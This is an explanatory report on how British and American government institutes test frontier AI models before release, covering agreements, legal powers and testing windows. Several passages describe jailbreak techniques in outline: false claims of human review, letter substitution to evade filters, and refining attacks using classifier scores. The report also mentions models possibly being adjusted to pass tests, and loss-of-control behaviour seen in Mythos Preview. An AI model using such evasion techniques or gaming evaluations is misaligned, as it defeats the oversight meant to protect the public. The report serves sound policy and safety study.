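# Has government testing of AI models before launch changed what was released?

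## What are the government AI institutes, and what would count as an effect on a release?

Two government bodies, one British and one American, test some of the most capable AI models before their public release. This is called pre-deployment testing. It can cover the model or the product built on it, and companies take part voluntarily. The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both concentrate on "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose systems of their day, and look mainly for ways a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. There is good evidence that the tests take place, but much less about what they have changed in the models released.

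### The British institute

The British government founded its institute in reaction to ChatGPT. The ministerial foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) called the chatbot's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute on 26 October 2023. The science secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), described it as the permanent successor to a temporary taskforce, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The institute opened the following week at an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first job was to set up ways to test new models before they launched.

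Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that DSIT had employed only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested one frontier model before its release, though Hogarth did not name the model.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in a new government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's announcement of the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also introduced a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

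People disagreed about how much this changed. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and that Hogarth insisted security had always been the focus. Meyer pointed out that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on bias and the manipulation of public opinion. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. After February 2025, there is therefore little reason to expect UK AISI's tests to prompt a developer to fix a biased model, and more reason to look for effects on releases in biology, chemistry, hacking and crime.

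According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, in July 2026 the prime minister divided DSIT's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet directly.

### The American institute

The Biden administration set up US AISI as a result of the president's 2023 executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum committing their institutes to work together on testing.

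On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that US AISI would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The duties set out in the statement changed less than his language suggested. CAISI would stay in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine AI systems from rival countries and represent American interests against foreign regulation. FedScoop judged at the time that CAISI's primary role was more or less the same as its predecessor's.

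Its leadership was less stable than its duties. In the spring of 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, White House officials worried about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that NIST's director would serve as acting director.

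By October the body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's description of CAISSI lists duties that begin almost word for word like those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The body has done nearly all of its testing since June 2025 under the name CAISI.

A change in who directs the staff probably matters more than the new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, around April 2026. According to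 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November staff were reporting to the White House and the center still had no permanent leader. If the account of the April invitation is right, it was already hard by the summer of 2026 to separate what American testers found from what American politicians wanted.

### Which companies signed, and what they agreed to

| Date | Government side | Companies | What they agreed to |
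|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Eleven countries, at the Bletchley Park summit | Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others | Collaboration on safety evaluations |
| 29 August 2024 | US AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluations before and after release; research; testing in classified settings where needed |

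The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were the first of their kind between the US government and AI companies. CAISI had renegotiated both by the time it announced the three new ones. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). The five companies did not include Meta, a party to the Bletchley agreement, although news reports described the agreements as covering every major American frontier developer.

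Some of the British government's other deals with AI companies are easy to mistake for testing agreements. The one it signed with Anthropic in February 2025 was about using AI in public services and research. UK AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the institute describes as an expansion of an existing collaboration.

The 2024 and 2026 announcements cover access in much more depth than the consequences of testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says US AISI planned to work with its British partner to give the two companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* refers to "voluntary product improvements". Neither mentions any duty for companies to act on findings or make them public.

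### Testing what a model can do, and testing what stops it

A capability test measures what a model can do, for example in biology or hacking, whether or not it would normally refuse. To find out how much a model could help a novice with dangerous chemistry, testers can ask it a large set of expert-written questions and mark the answers. CAISI worked with the company Scale AI on such a test, DualChem, which Scale published in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and all are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge could serve a good or a bad purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives Scale's results for roughly 30 models, which were generally right about half the time. The best was right about 67% of the time. Scale keeps the data private because a model that saw the questions in training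 can score well without having the skill.

Refusals interfere with this kind of measurement because a model that declines to answer scores no points, and testers don't learn what it would have told a user who got around the refusal. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST acknowledged in May 2026.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, such as refusals trained into the model, filters, monitoring and account bans. Many products also have a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A safeguard test measures how hard these protections are to get past. The tester starts with a request that the system blocks, then rewrites it, for example by adding a false claim that a human has already reviewed the matter, or by replacing some letters with other characters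 so that a filter misses the words it screens for. A trick that gets the answer through is called a jailbreak, and one that works across many dangerous requests is a universal jailbreak. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) mentions both of these tricks among the findings of CAISI's work with Anthropic. When UK AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024, it found their safeguards vulnerable to "even basic" jailbreaks.

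Capability tests and safeguard tests can overlap. DualChem also looks at whether models hold back, and in most cases they answered even the questions they had themselves rated as potentially dual-use. But the two kinds of test call for different responses from a developer. A jailbreak is similar to an ordinary software flaw, in that the developer can retrain a classifier on examples of the trick and try again, possibly within days. There is no such patch for a model that knows a great deal about pathogens. The developer can strengthen the safeguards around that knowledge, restrict who gets the model, train it differently or decide that the risk is acceptable. So one would expect safeguard tests to lead to more visible changes than capability tests, even if the capability findings were more serious.

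### From the testers to the developer and the public

Testers report their findings privately to the developer first, and the developer decides what to change, if anything. Testing under the agreements also informs the government. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who give feedback on evaluations, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. A finding may therefore influence officials without ever becoming public.

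The public learns about government testing from developers' system cards and from the institutes' own publications. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, usually published at launch, and the developer chooses how much to include about the government's part. The institutes' blog posts and technical reports are more independent, but many are not about pre-deployment testing. For example, NIST lists work on models that the Chinese company Z.ai had already released.

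The totals that officials give are hard to use for the same reason. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST gave that figure just after mentioning tests both before and after release, and didn't break it down. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing DSIT's annual report, credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. This count is more useful because developers can fix vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show how many they fixed before launch. SecureWorld proposed a better standard, which is to judge CAISI by whether its assessments change what companies release and how they release it.

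### Five kinds of observable effect

An observable effect is a change to a release that outsiders can see or that a party to the testing has publicly described. There are five places to look for one.

- A changed date: the developer launches later than it had planned, or cancels the launch. A long gap between the first test and the release is not enough, since the plan may have allowed for it.
- Changed access: the model reaches different people from those the developer had intended. The clearest case is a limited release, in which selected customers get the model first and general access comes later or never. If officials elsewhere in government impose the limit, it counts as an effect of testing only to the extent that the institute's findings informed them.
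- A changed model: the developer alters what the model can do, or how it behaves apart from refusing dangerous requests. Removing hazardous material from the training data and training again would qualify.
- Changed safeguards: the developer blocks a jailbreak, retrains a classifier, adds monitoring or teaches the model to refuse more reliably. Training of this last sort does alter the model itself, but its purpose is to prevent misuse, so it belongs here.
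- A changed document only: the system card gains an account of the government's tests, or a more cautious estimate of some risk, and the product stays as it was.

A single finding can have several of these effects. For example, a developer that delays a launch for a week to repair a classifier has changed both the date and the safeguards. Outsiders can most easily check changes to dates and access, at least where the company had announced its plans. For changes to models and safeguards, they often have to rely on what the developer or the institute says.

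Even a visible change may have had another cause, and outsiders cannot see what the developer would have released without the test. While an institute is testing a model, the developer's own staff are usually testing it too, often alongside private contractors, and any of them may find the same flaw. Launch dates also slip because of bugs, shortages of computing power or a rival's announcement. Crediting a change to the institute therefore requires evidence of what the developer had planned before the test and what it changed afterwards, and preferably a statement from someone involved that links the change to a particular finding. Such statements are useful but may be biased, because a company benefits from looking cooperative and an institute from looking influential. The lack of a statement is also inconclusive. For example, some of the models that CAISI had evaluated by May 2026 were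 still unreleased, and outsiders cannot tell whether the tests contributed to that.

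## Can an institute stop or delay a launch?

No law gives UK AISI or CAISI the power to hold back a model, and companies choose whether to let either body test their models. An institute can delay a launch only by persuading the developer or another part of government that has legal powers. The second route became important in the United States in 2026.

### What the agreements provide

When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said a planned bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties. The government had not introduced the bill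 by the end of 2025, and testing in 2026 still depended on the companies' consent.

NIST's short summary of the 2024 U.S. agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't specify a minimum testing window, what the testers must keep confidential, whether they may publish a finding over a company's objection, or what happens if they think a model is unsafe to release. The right to publish matters most here, because an institute that could publish an alarming result the week before a launch would have some leverage over the developer, even without legal power.

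### From reporting duties to voluntary vetting

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did impose some duties on developers, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security of the finished model and the results of their own safety tests. They did not have to let the government run tests or wait for permission to launch. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in effect because they did not depend on the reporting duties.

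Trump signed his own order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, after shelving a draft in May. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the draft would have given the government access to a model for 90 days, which the final version cut to 30. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* pointed out that both the draft and the final text ruled out compulsory approval of that kind.

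The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that a developer may choose to follow:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides this after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
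3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports have often said, so the public launch could be later still. A developer that had planned to launch to everyone at once would presumably have to release to the partners first. But 30 days is a maximum, so a review could take only a weekend.

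The order gives CAISI no named role, and its parent agency, NIST, is only consulted, through the commerce secretary and NIST's director. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make the model "covered". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director would both set the standard and decide which models met it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed bringing in federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money. Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold, which makes it difficult to plan a launch date around the review.

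### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but would not describe its contents. Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official also gave no details of the measurements or of how the government would report results. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

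The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting in Washington to go through the document. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed at the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They described these terms:

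- The framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not let the public download them, and only those with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly.
- The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log every access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

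Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but it also leaves the developer little time to retrain the model. The developer is therefore more likely to respond by changing the safeguards or which customers get access.

The official explained the decision not to publish by saying that unclassified material is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, called the decision "baffling". In a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, he objected to governing such an important technology through rules that were both secret and voluntary. By September a coalition from the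 left and right was asking for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the large companies that had already read the rules.

It also makes the effects of testing harder to trace. If a company waits three weeks between giving the government a model and launching it, outsiders cannot compare the wait with what the framework asks for. They also don't know what is supposed to happen after a worrying result. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* noted that the programme gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a release, and that it was unclear what action could follow if a model proved dangerous.

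The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and apparently remained so into December. By then the administration's public announcements were mostly about a different arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI). Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

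In October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which began by telling companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its chairs and the companies' leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, described the accord as "nonbinding" and gave the end of the month as the deadline for hiring outside auditors. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews were in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will check whether a company's controls work. This could make launches safer, but it is separate from government testing, and none of the four layers gives the government a veto.

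### Who can restrict a model

The Commerce Department can stop or delay a launch through export controls, which let it require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. In June 2026 it used them to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in practice took both models off the market. Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but a company that cannot reliably tell foreign users from American ones may have to withdraw a product from everybody. CAISI is part of the same department, but its agreements with developers do not give it this power.

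The European Union has more direct powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, using the developer's interface or source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

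Even so, the EU does not approve models before launch. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's criteria for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets them. The developer can then release the model without waiting for an answer. The AI Office's strongest power is to remove a model from the European market or limit its sale there, and it has no power over sales elsewhere.

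California, New York and Illinois have also passed AI laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes their common core as published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. None of these measures requires a developer to get a state's approval before launching a model.

### The bills in Congress

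By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models, a power its testers lack. Each bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up a system of evaluations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
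| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |

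The SAFE AI Act would change government testers' role the most. They would examine models before companies used them internally, as well as before public launch, and an unfavourable result could lead directly to an order from the commerce secretary. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay Hashim and colleagues called "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI.

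The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and none had become law. The administration has preferred to work with companies instead of regulating them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this policy at the signing of the accord. Pressure for regulation had been building since the summer. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a broad coalition asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

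### How voluntary is the testing?

Some observers think that companies already have less choice than the agreements suggest. They reason that a government that can pull a product from the market does not need a licensing law, because its requests are hard to refuse. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Ropes & Gray had warned more cautiously in June that a voluntary scheme that many companies join tends to become an expected standard, and that those that stay out might face informal pressure. Within weeks, the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models for review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

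In July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wide release of GPT-5.6, after pushing the company to begin with a limited one. The White House rejects this account. In a statement added to *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, an official said, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", that any testing was voluntary, and that the June order barred compulsory licensing.

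That correctly describes CAISI's powers and the June order, but the order protects companies less than the official implied. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. Section 3(c) does not forbid the government to restrict a model under another law, and a later section expressly preserves departments' existing powers, which include export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced would need another legal basis for a challenge.

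The word "voluntary" covers two separate decisions, letting the government test a model and changing a launch because the government asks. There is fairly good evidence that companies give access willingly. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements in 2024, well before the Commerce Department took any commercial model off the market. OpenAI has since asked for more federal testing, and Lehane wanted Congress to strengthen CAISI. Meta's case is less clear because the White House had to press the company in public. This suggests that a large company could stay out for a time, but that doing so had political consequences.

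Companies are probably less free to ignore a request about a launch. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, and the administration pressed OpenAI to stagger its release. OpenAI complied but said this was not how it preferred to release models. It may have had other reasons to agree, such as keeping good relations with a large customer or real concern about hacking. But any company in its position would have had to consider what the department might do if it refused. A few weeks later, Lehane complained about an "undefined federal process" and asked for consistent standards and timelines. Without them, a developer cannot easily tell whether an official's request is advice from the testers or a condition for launching.

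## How long did the testers have, and what were they given?

Because testing is voluntary, each developer also decides when testers get a model, which version they get and how long they have it. Developers have published little about this, especially about how long testers had.

### The promise of early access

The British government obtained its first promise of access in May 2023, before it had an institute. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for access at a Downing Street meeting, and all three agreed. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, before his officials had worked out what that meant. The officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which would have let them study the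 models' internal workings. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

The institute tested models on the companies' own computers, where staff could in principle watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. TIME reported that, as a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, the testers could ask about a harmless one that required the same skills.

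The promise made at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023 was broader but no more precise. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to cooperate on safety tests of new models before launch. The UK government's written statement from that day's session, *Safety Testing* (2023), was weaker. It named ten companies that recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, and it called for tests both before and after release. It neither committed any company to hand over a particular model nor set a minimum time for testing.

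### The dispute of 2024

Within three months, companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if UK AISI found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Gale (2024) in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to testing before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The government added that it expected developers to take "any relevant action ahead of launching" if the tests revealed risks, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Neither Hogarth nor the government said in these replies how long the tests would take.

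That spring, Politico reported that most of the companies were not giving access. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter summary of the story that only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, the most powerful model then available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first.

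Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Other people at the companies worried that testing might leak trade secrets or slow their launches.

UK AISI itself was more positive, and in May 2024 reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. By then it had tested one frontier model before release, probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later learned of a pre-release test of Gemini Ultra, and two of its sources said the test had found no significant new risks.

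A House of Commons committee was "concerned" by reports that the institute lacked access to models. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee asked the government which models the institute had tested, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to. It also asked the government to name any company that had refused access. A full answer would have shown much of what testing changes. The government eventually responded that work continued on securing access agreements, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Ministers have remained reluctant to give details. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had submitted their latest models, Narayan (2026) declined to give a "running commentary" in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

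It is unclear whether the companies broke a promise. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter suspected that the agreement was only the vague Bletchley statement. Another pointed out that the companies had not denied making a commitment when Politico asked. They probably broke no specific written commitment, but three of them did less than Sunak had announced.

### What the developers handed over

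Access widened from mid-2024. The table covers models for which some information about the version or the timing is public.

| Model and release | Testing window | Version tested | Days from release to a government report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | Not disclosed | Near-final | None on UK AISI's blog |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | Not disclosed ("limited period") | Pre-release version, including safeguards | 28 |
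| o1, 5 December 2024 | Not disclosed ("limited period") | Early version without all its safeguards | 13 |
| o3, April 2025 | More than 2 weeks for the outside tester with the longest access | Early versions and launch candidates; early safeguards for UK AISI | None on UK AISI's blog |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | UK AISI: May to July | Prototype safeguards; models with some guardrails removed | No separate report; general post on 13 September |
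| GPT-5, August 2025 | UK AISI: May to August | Prototype safeguards; models with some guardrails removed | No separate report; general post on 13 September |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Length unclear | Pre-release snapshot | Less than 4 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Length unclear | Unclear | 25 |

The figure for o3 comes from OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The next option on the form was "more than three weeks", so the longest access was between two and three weeks. A government institute may not have been the tester with the longest access, because OpenAI had also given o3 to three private testing organisations. OpenAI limited the number of queries outside testers could send, though the limit was higher than for ordinary customers. Testers also needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from the period before release.

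The 25 days for GPT-6 Astra also need careful interpretation, because UK AISI's report of 28 September may not describe the tests done before launch. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested the model before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), but the report was about a "new evaluation" on simulated attacks through the software that a target relies on. Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute in September.

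The evidence is better on depth of access, which seems to have increased. A forum post about the June 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that Anthropic had given UK AISI only "maximally shallow access". The post inferred this from Anthropic's model card, which described techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. By 2026 UK AISI was testing models with open internet access and some filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that in one such test the institute had worked without the classifiers that normally block hacking requests.

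### How a short window weakens a test

To test whether a model can break into a computer, the institutes have to build software that lets it act. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described how this software works:

1. It sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with the action it wants to take.
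3. The software converts the reply into a command and runs it on an isolated virtual computer.
4. It adds the result to the record and starts again.

In US AISI's hacking tests, a model failed if it had produced 100 messages without submitting the solution.

The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. In a test of hacking ability, if the software can't find a usable command in the model's reply, nothing runs and the model uses up one of its 100 messages. The model could therefore fail even if it knew how to carry out the attack.

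For o1, the testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, found that some problems remained, went back to a set of practice tasks to reduce them, and ran the full set again. These repairs took up part of an already limited period, leaving less time to find out what o1 could do at its best. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI had described only one full run.

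Even after the repairs, the institutes warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 had a lower success rate on software engineering tasks than the best comparison model. o1 may have been worse at software engineering, the fault may still have been lowering its score, or the testers' software may have suited the other model better. In the Claude test, the institutes had tuned their agents particularly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers would have needed more time, or a version of o1 that worked properly, to tell these explanations apart.

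A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools, more attempts or more computing power. In both joint tests, the institutes spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, and they acknowledged that their results could therefore understate what the models could do. In 2026, UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent could use changed both its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

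Users have far longer than the testers to experiment with a model. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that users would find more ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards. Short tests therefore tend to overestimate how well a model's safeguards work and underestimate what the model can do.

A late finding is also hard to act on. Testers might discover three days before a launch that a model gives unusually good advice on growing a pathogen. To remove that ability, the developer would have to retrain the model, repeat its own safety tests and ideally return the new version to the institute, and it would almost certainly miss its launch date. Adding a filter would take much less work, and the developer could even launch on time and add the filter later.

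Testing an earlier version gives the developer more time, but the results may not apply to the version that is released. The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version, and they made no claims about how other versions would perform. Abilities can change too. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that about a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, a newer version completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. An institute that tests early would need to test again near the launch to catch such a change.

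More testing time would not solve everything. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, pointed out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic had seen the model's most worrying behaviour only when its own staff were using it under monitoring. Some of that behaviour involved long chains of actions across networks, which are hard to reproduce in a short test. The institute concluded that testing before deployment was still necessary but could not be the main means of control. It wanted developers to release models in stages and keep monitoring them in use. This is a good argument against relying on any single test, but an extra month would still have helped with ordinary problems such as o1's faulty tool calls.

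### From one-off tests to continuous access

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described a different arrangement, in which testers kept their access across several versions and launches. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that UK AISI began attacking its safeguards against biological misuse in May, as ongoing work not tied to a particular launch. The two teams met roughly once a week until August, by which time OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would test it again.

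OpenAI also gave the institute models with some of their guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It turned off particular protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and it stopped its system from banning their accounts.

Anthropic gave similar access to both governments' testers. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company supplied versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They could also see the scores Anthropic's classifiers gave their attempts, so they knew when a change in wording brought them closer to getting through, even if the system still blocked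 the request. At critical times the teams were in touch every day.

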